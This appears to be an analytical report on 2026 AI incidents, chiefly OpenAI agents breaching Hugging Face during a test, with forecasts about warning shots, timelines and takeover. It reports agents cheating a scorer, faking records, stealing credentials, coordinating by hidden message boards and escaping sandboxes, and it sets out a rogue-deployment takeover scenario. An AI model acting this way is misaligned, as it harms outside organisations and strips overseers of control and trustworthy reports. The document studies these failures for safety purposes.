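Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. On June 27, responders knew within a day that agents were communicating and moving through the network, but they didn't recognise how serious this was. OpenAI says that even after July 5, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI had 46 days to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, counting from May 26, when an internal team first saw the behaviour, but for most of that time it didn't understand what it had found.

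OpenAI was also slow to connect the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity by agents in another ExploitGym run, but OpenAI at first had no reason to link it to Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

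### How long detection took

The detection lag is the time between an AI system's unauthorised act and its developer finding out. The disclosure delay is the further time before the public finds out. The table lists them separately because a company can be quick at one and slow at the other. Several of OpenAI's dates depend on its August 5 talk at the Black Hat security conference, where it described much of the earlier activity.

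| Incident | Act | Developer learned | Public learned | Detection lag | Disclosure delay | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board among OpenAI's agents | May 12 | About May 26 | By August 5 | About 14 days | Up to 71 days | An internal OpenAI team |
| Agents take control of OpenAI's software service | June 26 | July 5 | By August 5 | 9 days | Up to 31 days | OpenAI responders, after a crash |
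| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | 1 day | Hugging Face, by July 13 |
| Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | July 19 | July 19 | By August 5 | Hours | Up to 17 days | An OpenAI security tool |
| Agent escapes its limits in an OpenAI training run | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | Up to 5 days | Up to 5 days | OpenAI |

For the second row, July 5 is the better date for when OpenAI learned, because that is when it realised that agents controlled the service. Counting the June 27 alert instead would give a lag of one day. In the September case, an agent got around its internet restrictions and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

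The agents needed less than 13 hours to go from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers, and the nine-day detection lag was about 17 times as long. Even the fast detection on July 19 left them time to do more. OpenAI's tool raised the alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents stole more credentials and took control of the machine running their sandbox. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one of them completed the hacking task that the test had set.

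OpenAI claims the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the system reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and many of these agents wrote openly about cheating. However, METR and Redwood did not assess the claim, and a system tends to look good on an incident its designers have already studied.

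The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic announced on July 30 that its systems had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest case was in April, at least three months before the announcement. That interval includes both the time taken to detect the incident and the time taken to disclose it. So does the 84 days between an AI incident at Australia's Medicare portal on June 18 and September 10, when the Australian government heard about it.

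The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recorded unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI says the incidents involving the institute were separate from its own. If so, agents got around their limits in several places within a few months, which makes it harder to attribute all the incidents to one faulty service at one company.

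### Did the warnings match a forecast from 2020?

The figures quoted earlier, 90% for embezzlement, 60% for a destroyed building and 20% for a failed takeover, come from Rohin Shah. He gave them in 2020, in the discussion beneath Hubinger's post on homogeneity, along with 95% for minor damage. He assumed that progress is gradual, that the problem is still unsolved, and that AI systems capable of deliberately causing that much damage already do a significant share of the world's work. Without these assumptions his figures would have been lower, because developers might solve the problem before any warning came, or there might never have been a problem.

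| Grade | One of Shah's examples | Probability | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: some damage, mostly lost trust | A cleaning robot hides dust under a rug, knowing that its user would object | 95% | Happened |
| Moderate: comparable to a crime | A system that runs a company embezzles money | 90% | Happened |
| Major: great damage and huge news | A system blows up a building and hides its plan from everyone | 60% | Not yet |
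| Failed takeover | A system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% | No known case |

The attack on Hugging Face belongs in the moderate grade. A person who broke into a company's servers and copied its private code could go to prison. The attack was also huge news, but it did far less damage than destroying a building would. Shah's example of a major warning also involves a system that hides its plans from everyone so that they won't stop it. The agents in July worked hard to fool a scorer and only rarely considered hiding from people.

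Shah's forecast looks good so far, but it has not been tested rigorously. A single incident fulfilled both the 95% and the 90% predictions, and a forecaster who had given each of them 70% would look nearly as good. The other two predictions are unresolved. There is still time for a major warning, because AI systems are not yet doing a significant share of the world's work. Shah gave the 20% estimate mostly to avoid ruling the event out.

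Hubinger's prediction that there would be no warning shot for deception is harder to grade, because his definition required a deployed system to cause real harm. The July agents did real harm, but most of them were copies of a research system that OpenAI never released. They also aimed their deception at an automated scorer, and the harm came mainly from the break-in. By his definition, the incident is at most a weak warning about deception. It is a much clearer warning about cheating and unauthorised cooperation, and Shah, who didn't rule out laboratory cases, could reasonably count it as a warning shot.

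### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, has a more alarming interpretation of her own. She compares the attack with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass or read an answer file it was not supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. She feels that this incident is more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

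She has in mind a takeover that starts inside an AI company. If agents' ambition and cooperation increased by the same amount again, they might try to keep a hidden rogue deployment running on the company's computers. They could weaken the systems meant to find them and bring in newer, more capable agents as the company built them. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controlled how the company developed new systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems too.

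The incident supports some of this. The agents handed work to successors, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. On July 19, agents based on a different research system found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Nobody had recruited these agents, but they benefited from a break-in by agents they had never worked with, which is a small, accidental version of what Cotra fears.

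Her "halfway" is a judgment about severity, and nobody has a scale to check it against. There were enough July agents for the plan she describes, and they were willing to cooperate, but they had no known aim beyond passing a test. They also left tens of thousands of readable messages where their developer could find them. To carry out the plan, they would need different aims and much greater secrecy, which might appear with the next training run or take years.

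Cotra also thinks people may not get such a clear warning again before it is too late. Agents that put the same effort into fooling human investigators would be much harder to catch, and companies might train away the visible symptoms without removing the cause. This argument is more convincing than the claim about being halfway, because it doesn't depend on having a scale to measure against. The agents already knew how to fake parts of their own records, and were using the fakes to try to fool a scorer.

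She expects frontier agents to become capable of establishing a rogue deployment within about six months of August 2026, but she does not predict a takeover by then. The deadline is the end of February 2027, so the forecast is still open. The September 20 escape doesn't fulfil it, because OpenAI stopped the training run and the agent had only queried a chatbot. The forecast will be hard to judge even at the deadline, because agents might have the ability without using it, and a successful hidden deployment would not appear in any list of incidents.

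### The case for a calmer reading

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI had removed many of its agents' usual safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that giving them the instructions and software used in its commercial products could cut the rate by more than a factor of 100. Early tests also suggested that a second AI system that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

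This is a good reason not to expect customers' agents to behave like the ones in July. It is less reassuring about developers, who often run their newest and least familiar systems internally, with fewer safeguards, to find out what those systems can do. Cotra's takeover story begins in this kind of setting. Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of incidents would leave some if companies ran a hundred times as many agents.

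The test was also faulty. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew them away from their goal. Repairing the tasks would probably have prevented much of what happened. But the agents had learned some of their bad behaviour before they reached ExploitGym. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the main research system, it found that cheating had become more common over time. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased, because agents sometimes earned a reward for them. Unauthorised messages did not become more frequent overall, but the serious kind, in which agents shared data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

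OpenAI says it tries to repair broken training tasks but can't easily catch them all, because training is so large and its infrastructure is sometimes unreliable. Broken tasks are therefore an ordinary part of building AI systems. If a few of them can teach one system to break into things, other systems are likely to learn to do the same.

The most fundamental objection is that the agents were only software pursuing a fixed goal. Fortune (2026) made this argument in July, before the full reports came out, and suggested that the agents might not have thought they were cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as exploring what it could do, with some caution. On this view, the agents were thorough rather than malicious, and it is wrong to call their behavior a conspiracy.

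The later evidence supports part of this. Nothing in either investigation suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face or stay in control of its computers. But many of them recognised that the attack was out of bounds, contrary to Fortune's suggestion that they may not have seen it as cheating. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI itself describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

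Even a fixed and harmless goal would not be very reassuring. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the outside team classified, 66 aimed to get shared infrastructure or credentials in general, beyond what they needed to pass. This is the instrumental convergence that Yudkowsky's argument relies on. The paperclip maximizer is also software pursuing a fixed goal. It differs from these agents in how much it can do and how long it keeps its goal.

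The sceptics are right that this was not an attempted takeover. Their explanation makes the incident a more useful warning, because it shows that agents can cause serious trouble without any grand aim. In this report's terms, it was a partial escape, because the agents got far beyond their limits but OpenAI could still shut them down. It was also a warning shot, because it did real harm that people could learn from in time.

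### What the record says about each account

The visible failures of 2026, some of which involved large groups, fit the human-level account quite well, but the superhuman account also allows for such failures in the weaker AIs that precede a superhuman one. The 2026 failures are therefore evidence for one account over the other only to the extent that they were more likely under it.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that the accounts are equally likely, and treats them as rivals for simplicity. They judge that a year like 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if the human-level account is right and an 80% chance if the superhuman account is. Their probability for the human-level account should then rise to

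$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53.$$

These percentages are invented, but a much larger gap between them would be hard to justify, because the superhuman account rules out visible failures only for the final system.

The Hugging Face attack strengthens one premise of the human-level account. It showed that hundreds of separate agents can organise a long project without a person directing them, at least when they are copies of similar systems with similar tasks and a place to leave messages. Before July, this was reasonable to doubt. The agents also gained access that a lone agent would have struggled to get. The superhuman account is compatible with the premise about coordination but doesn't depend on it.

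The agents also made mistakes. They spent days on a check that did not exist, some crashed their own runs during experiments, and they crashed a service whose failure alerted their developer. Agents like these are not yet good at predicting what people will notice, so the superhuman account's more worrying prediction, that failures become rarer as systems improve, is still untested. As in Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn, a fall in incidents over the next few years would not show whether the systems had become safer or better at avoiding notice.

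The break-ins provide very little evidence about whether AI systems aim to take over. No investigator has shown that any of these agents was seeking lasting control over people. The outside team did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI. Both accounts start with systems whose aims conflict seriously with human interests, and an agent pursuing a better test score is weak evidence that such systems will exist.

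The record also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Agents had taken control of OpenAI's software service, and OpenAI discovered this on July 5 because their traffic crashed the service. Ten agents that generated little traffic might have kept that control for months. Suppose people notice 80% of clumsy incidents but only 5% of careful ones, and a year's list contains eight clumsy incidents and one careful one. The best estimate of the true totals would be ten clumsy incidents and 20 careful ones, although the list would make careful incidents look rare.

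## How long will AI systems stay near human level?

In the human-level account, people have time to learn only if AI systems stay dangerous but beatable for long enough. Published estimates of how long AI systems will stay near human level range from months to decades, partly because forecasters define the start and end of that period differently.

### Christiano's short timetable

Judging by the rate of progress in 2022, Christiano expected little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. People often overlook this because he has a reputation for expecting gradual progress. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems will ultimately be wildly superhuman, and adds that there probably won't be strong technological hurdles right around human level. He thought AI could go from doing a tiny minority of the world's intellectual work to a large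 majority of it over a few years.

He predicts that the world will be unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, of AI having a large impact. This also suggests that AI systems will stay near human level only briefly, but we can't work out how long from his prediction, because systems might pass human level at any point between those two events.

Christiano expects AI to help with research in small ways well before it can double the pace of AI research, and he thinks systems that can double it could also greatly speed up alignment research. This prediction may soon be tested. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3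 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the part about what might slow it down.

Safety work shows less sign of speeding up to match. METR also asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, a large part of safety research. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

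### What a few years near human level would change

Some researchers who take AI takeover seriously think the superhuman account leaves out an important stage. Suppose that for several years, AI systems are about as good as people at software engineering, computer security and other remote work. By the time a vastly superhuman system arrived, almost everyone would know that AI was a huge deal, especially the staff of AI companies. Researchers could study when human-level systems turn against their developers and test remedies. They could also use these systems to do alignment research or to guard against stronger ones. One of these researchers thinks that three years at this stage would make a takeover about three times less likely.

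Defenders of the superhuman account reply that even if AI capabilities rise slowly, there will still be a first critical try, when people must control a system that could take over if they fail. They also doubt that anyone can predict the period near human level well enough to plan around it.

Progress on individual skills gives some idea of how long AI systems might stay near human level, but the time varies widely between skills. By one rough count, chess programs took about forty years to go from the level of human players to far beyond it, Go programs took eight, and programs that recognise dogs in photographs took five. Employers may switch to a program long before its accuracy is superhuman, because once it is accurate enough for a job, it is usually also quicker and cheaper than a person.

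AI systems could also stay near human level for years without showing many warning signs. One researcher gives about a 60% chance that, in the vast majority of contexts, AI systems won't scheme until somewhat after they outperform top human experts at nearly everything. If that is right, human-level systems would be useful and fairly safe, but people would have few real cases of scheming to learn from.

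### From automated coding to superintelligence

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the time from an "automated coder" to superintelligence. An automated coder is a system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. A superintelligence must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

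The forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at ten years or perhaps a bit more. Even a forecaster known for short timelines therefore sees about a one in five chance that it takes a decade or longer.

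Much of this uncertainty is about "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automating coding helps less and less as a company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, and might lead to systems with better taste still. Suppose AI's speed-up of research first doubles in a time $T$, and each later doubling takes $b$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

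$$T(1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{n-1}) = T\,\frac{1 - b^n}{1 - b}.$$

If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take about 11 months when $b = 0.7$ and about 30 months when $b = 1.2$. A value of about 0.7 underlies *AI 2027*. In the December 2025 model, the median is 1.2 if only taste improves, though doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which makes progress faster than $b = 1.2$ suggests.

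Nobody knows how good AI's research taste is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff judged open-ended work and found nothing useful in the tests that AI systems designed. Both results could be right, since training works best where a computer can check the answer. If so, AI research might speed up quickly in some areas and stay dependent on people in others.

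The same update lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress, because the model now includes the time it takes to train a new system before an improvement takes effect. The model still leaves out the possibility that robots and AI systems will speed up chip production. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, thinks that if this were included, the step from automated coding to matching top experts would be quite unlikely to take more than five years. He also allows that unknown bottlenecks could rule out the shortest times.

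These forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out regulation and pauses like the ones OpenAI announced in 2026, either of which could give people more time. As of late November 2026, the AI Futures Project's blog listed no newer forecast.

Subtracting the forecast dates of two milestones can give the wrong estimate of the time between them. In the podcast, Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and for AI that matches top experts are about three years apart, yet his median for the time between them is only about 1.25 years. To see how this can happen, suppose the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2036, and the next milestone follows after one, eight and one years respectively. The median dates are 2032 and 2037, which are five years apart, but the median wait is one year.

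### The case for a longer wait

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) leave open whether the transformation would take months or decades. They estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, is growing about tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase improves AI by the same modest amount, AI will improve steadily. If ability grows in proportion to effective computing power, it will grow exponentially, and AI that improves itself could make it grow faster still until some obstacle slows it.

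They also use a different endpoint from the AI Futures Project. They require superintelligence to outperform large organisations of people, while Lifland compares it with the best individuals. Neither endpoint marks when people could no longer win, which might happen before or after both.

Forecasts of when the near-human period will start are just as sensitive to assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. According to the paper, one of those 33 could move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially. Partly because of this problem, the August update gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

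Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasts rely too heavily on tidy tests. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which show that the length of real research tasks AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as a guide to everyday work. But METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up research considerably even if it still struggles with long, messy tasks.

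IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* takes a sensible middle position. It finds that there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but that we know less about how much automation would speed up AI progress.

### How long would the dangerous period last?

Task lengths allow a rough calculation. METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task, timed by how long people take, that the system completes half the time. If systems are dangerous but beatable while their horizon grows from $L_1$ to $L_2$, and the horizon doubles every $D$ months, that period lasts

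$$D \log_2 \frac{L_2}{L_1}.$$

If the dangerous period runs from when AI systems can do month-long tasks to when they can do year-long ones, task length has to grow twelvefold, or double about 3.6 times. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. At that rate, the period would last a little over 14 months. METR's January 2026 figure, a doubling every 89 days since 2024, would make it between 10 and 11 months. The table also includes a hypothetical rate of one doubling a year, to represent much slower progress on real work.

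| Tasks at the start and end of the dangerous period | Doublings | One every 89 days | One every 4 months | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month to one year | 3.6 | 10 months | 14 months | 3.6 years |
| One month to ten years | 6.9 | 20 months | 28 months | 6.9 years |
| One working day to one year | 8.0 | 23 months | 32 months | 8.0 years |

If a full response takes two years, as in the earlier example, the shortest periods in the table are too short to complete one, and the longest leaves time for four attempts. People get more than twice as long to respond if systems become dangerous when they can do day-long tasks instead of month-long ones. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that large groups of agents can already do real harm, which is a reason to count from an early starting point.

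However, a system that can complete long tasks may still lack the skills to take over. It might write software for a year without knowing how to deceive an investigator or keep a power station running. Reliability also matters, because a system that completes each step of a ten-step plan half the time will complete the whole plan about once in a thousand attempts. On the other hand, a group can finish much longer projects than any one of its members could, as the July agents did by passing work to their successors.

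The measurements are also least reliable for the long tasks that matter most to this calculation. In May 2026, METR said that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then, and a month of full-time work is about ten times that long. METR's November update adds much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

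Cheating also makes it harder to measure how capable a system is. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it scored the system's attempts to cheat. It detected these more often than in any other public system it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. Counting this as a failure makes the system look less able, but counting it as a success means the score includes a skill that the task was not meant to measure, though a takeover would need it.

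### There is no single human level

All these estimates treat ability as one quantity that passes human level at some moment. Real systems are far ahead of people in some skills and behind in others. Genewein and colleagues list cases in which AI found nearly a thousand security holes in Linux and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best system scored only 12% on a test of long professional tasks. Every system scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance (Tamindir, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, 2026). Safety filters lowered some of the scores in cybersecurity and biology.

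Even a single skill can look very different from one test to the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a legal software company praising GPT-6 Astra for approaching legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". The praise came from OpenAI's own announcement in September, two months before the zeros in law. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra later in November and said it passed another legal test at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

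Hacking shows how quickly one skill can pull ahead of others. OpenAI's safety policy has two thresholds for cyber capability, "High" and the more serious "Critical". OpenAI first treated a system as High on February 5, 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and first named one Critical about seven months later, on September 1, with GPT-6 Astra. It applied the High label as a precaution, so the true interval may have been shorter. OpenAI set both thresholds itself, and reaching Critical does not mean that a system could take over. Still, someone who judged Astra by its legal work would have had little idea how well it could hack.

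Under the human-level account, uneven skills should lead to more visible blunders. A system that is superb at hacking but poor at judging what people will notice is likely to break in somewhere and get caught. In the alignment part of the November test, systems broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. People could see many failures like these before any system had all the skills that Karnofsky's story requires, including making money, recruiting allies and running a headquarters.

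Uneven skills could also shorten the warning time, because a system might need only one dangerous skill to take over. Suppose AI becomes dangerously good at hacking in 2026, at biology in 2028 and at predicting people's reactions in 2031. If a takeover needs all three, people have five years of warning after hacking becomes dangerous. If biology is enough, they have two years, and the system that takes over might still be very bad at other skills, such as contract law. Hacking alone seems less likely to be enough, since people could disconnect machines and rebuild, though the damage might be enormous. AI research may be the most dangerous single skill, because a system that excels at it could build a successor with the skills it lacks.

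This last possibility means the superhuman account could apply sooner, because AI systems need not first pass through a stage of being roughly human at everything. If judgment is the last skill to reach human level, the first system with human-level judgment may already be far better than any person at hacking and research. Earlier systems would have made many mistakes that people noticed, but one ordinary upgrade could eliminate most of them.

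## Would fixing the failures of human-level systems make stronger ones safe?

Catching a failure in one AI system helps with the next only if the lesson still applies. A developer might catch a system stealing computing power and retrain it until it stops, then find a year later that a more capable system steals in a way the retraining didn't cover. Yudkowsky expects this to be the usual pattern, while Christiano thinks people can learn a lot before such failures become fatal.

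They agree that there will be a first critical try. The version of *AGI Ruin* on the website of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, lists several abilities that would make a system critical. One is being smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines. What matters is what the system could do, not what its developer is using it for, so a company could reach its critical try during a routine evaluation without knowing it. Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible, and he expects that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

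### Two reasons early lessons might not carry over

According to point 10 of *AGI Ruin*, developers correct a system by letting it act, marking the bad results and adjusting it, but they can't do this with an act that kills them. They have to train the system where bad behaviour is harmless and hope that it also behaves well where bad behaviour is dangerous. For example, an agent might learn not to take passwords from a test server, where a password is worth very little. This is weak evidence about what it would do with a password that gave it control of its developer's whole network. Yudkowsky adds in point 12 that a problem suppressed by a first patch may come back in a smarter system, because that system has options the weaker one lacked.

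Yudkowsky's point 13 is that many problems won't appear while systems are weak. His example is a system that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Having no better information, he guesses that this deception is about average in how early it appears, so around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after it. That estimate depends on the guess. If deception were the fourth of 20 problems to appear, 16 would come later, but if it were the eighteenth, only two would.

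Researchers can try to produce problems in the laboratory before they would otherwise appear. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, but he doubts that researchers would foresee every dangerous problem and reproduce each one in a form whose solution also works on the real problem.

Anthropic has tried the method on a small scale. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and put it in a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude systems never did. Researchers can therefore produce a dangerous behaviour on purpose and study it safely, although here a real attack had already shown them what to look for.

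### What Christiano says in reply

Christiano's first disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can already study toy versions of alignment failures and work toward standards for understanding a system's inner workings that they can't yet meet. He worries more that nothing forces developers to do this work. A company can probably build a valuable product without solving alignment, so failures won't settle the argument in time, unlike in most engineering.

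His ninth disagreement is a reply to the leap in points 10 and 12. No foreseeable way of building AI requires one big jump from low to high intelligence, he says, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually gets smarter. Small steps help because developers can check for new faults after each one. Suppose there are ten upgrades, each with a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault, and developers catch a share $c$ of the faults. The chance that at least one gets through is

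$$1 - \bigl(1 - 0.1(1-c)\bigr)^{10}.$$

This is 65% if they catch none, 40% if they catch half and about 10% if they catch nine in ten. Christiano's reply therefore works well for faults that people can find by looking.

Fixing failures in human-level systems works less well for faults that depend on opportunity. Training that makes a system only slightly better at hacking could give it its first real chance of escaping. Point 14 of *AGI Ruin* makes a similar argument about a system that sees it could kill and replace its programmers. Even if the system's abilities grew gradually, that option might first appear only when the system could actually carry it out.

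Christiano's sixteenth disagreement answers point 13. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, people die regardless of any other problems, and if they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them. He concludes that the other problems don't change the overall odds much.

This is a good answer to the claim that half of the problems will be invisible, but it assumes deception is either solved or unsolved. The danger is a partial fix that makes deception so rare in tests that developers wrongly believe they have solved it. Honesty also can't reveal an aim that a system hasn't formed yet. Bostrom's imaginary system wants to please its sponsor, and even if it were honest, it couldn't disclose the plan to use electrodes before thinking of it.

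### Is the Apollo 1 comparison still fair?

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, AI developers retrain a misbehaving system without diagnosing the problem, whereas NASA engineers traced the Apollo 1 fire to a probable cause, a worn wire. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that NASA could learn from the fire because its plans were already close to working. They wrote in 2025 that nobody could analyze in detail what goes wrong inside an AI system.

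By September 2026, this was no longer quite fair. Anthropic had investigated four incidents in which Claude systems broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises, including one from January that its first search had missed. Its staff restarted the Claude systems from chosen points in the transcripts of three incidents, changed the evidence they saw, and counted how often they still went ahead.

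Two of the break-ins looked alike from outside but had different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of the unmodified replays. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that the internet was a simulation. At one decision point, it admitted that its target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when given extra evidence, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. A blunt statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

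Anthropic also had to correct its first diagnosis. In July, it said the systems seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had said this of only about 1% of them.

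The investigation found a likely contributor to the biased reasoning but could not identify a root cause like NASA's damaged wire. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early exercises meant to teach it appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that it couldn't finish an impossible task. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable, and it now regards that decision as a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the released version averaged about 4.1, while an experimental version with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

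Anthropic therefore knows one change in training that makes this failure milder. That is more than Yudkowsky and Soares gave developers credit for, but Anthropic can't explain the failure the way NASA could explain how its fire started and why it spread. Without such an explanation, nobody can say whether the exercises will still work on a system that is much better at hacking.

### Do fixes work on larger and newer systems?

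The most systematic evidence comes from an August 2026 paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* tested whether AI agents could find fixes by themselves for ten failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open system of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours.

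The agents' score on each test was the share of the possible improvement they achieved,

$$\frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}},$$

so raising a system from 0.6 to 0.9 would count as 75%. They had to improve on three to five public tests at once, and the researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the system's general abilities. The researchers also kept back one test for each failure, which the agents never saw.

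For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untreated system on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on systems 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the humans could not test and revise their ideas. When agents practised on only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. A fix that people develop against a single incident might also fail to generalise.

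However, the researchers applied each method afresh to the larger system. This shows that a method can work more than once, but not that a repaired system stays repaired as it becomes more capable. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to make systems better at long tasks. The increase in size was also modest next to the roughly thousandfold growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Finally, the agents need a test score to improve, and Chen and colleagues accept that their method cannot help when a failure is new or too rare in weaker systems for anyone to have built a test, which is the situation point 13 describes.

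One of their experiments came closer to the case that matters, where a weaker system has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the early version had already received some training with alignment data.

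Comparisons between successive Claude systems provide mixed evidence. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no solution within the rules and measured how often each system did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's computers. A second simulation measured attempts to escape a sandbox during ordinary technical work.

| System, from older to newer | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape from the sandbox |
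|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

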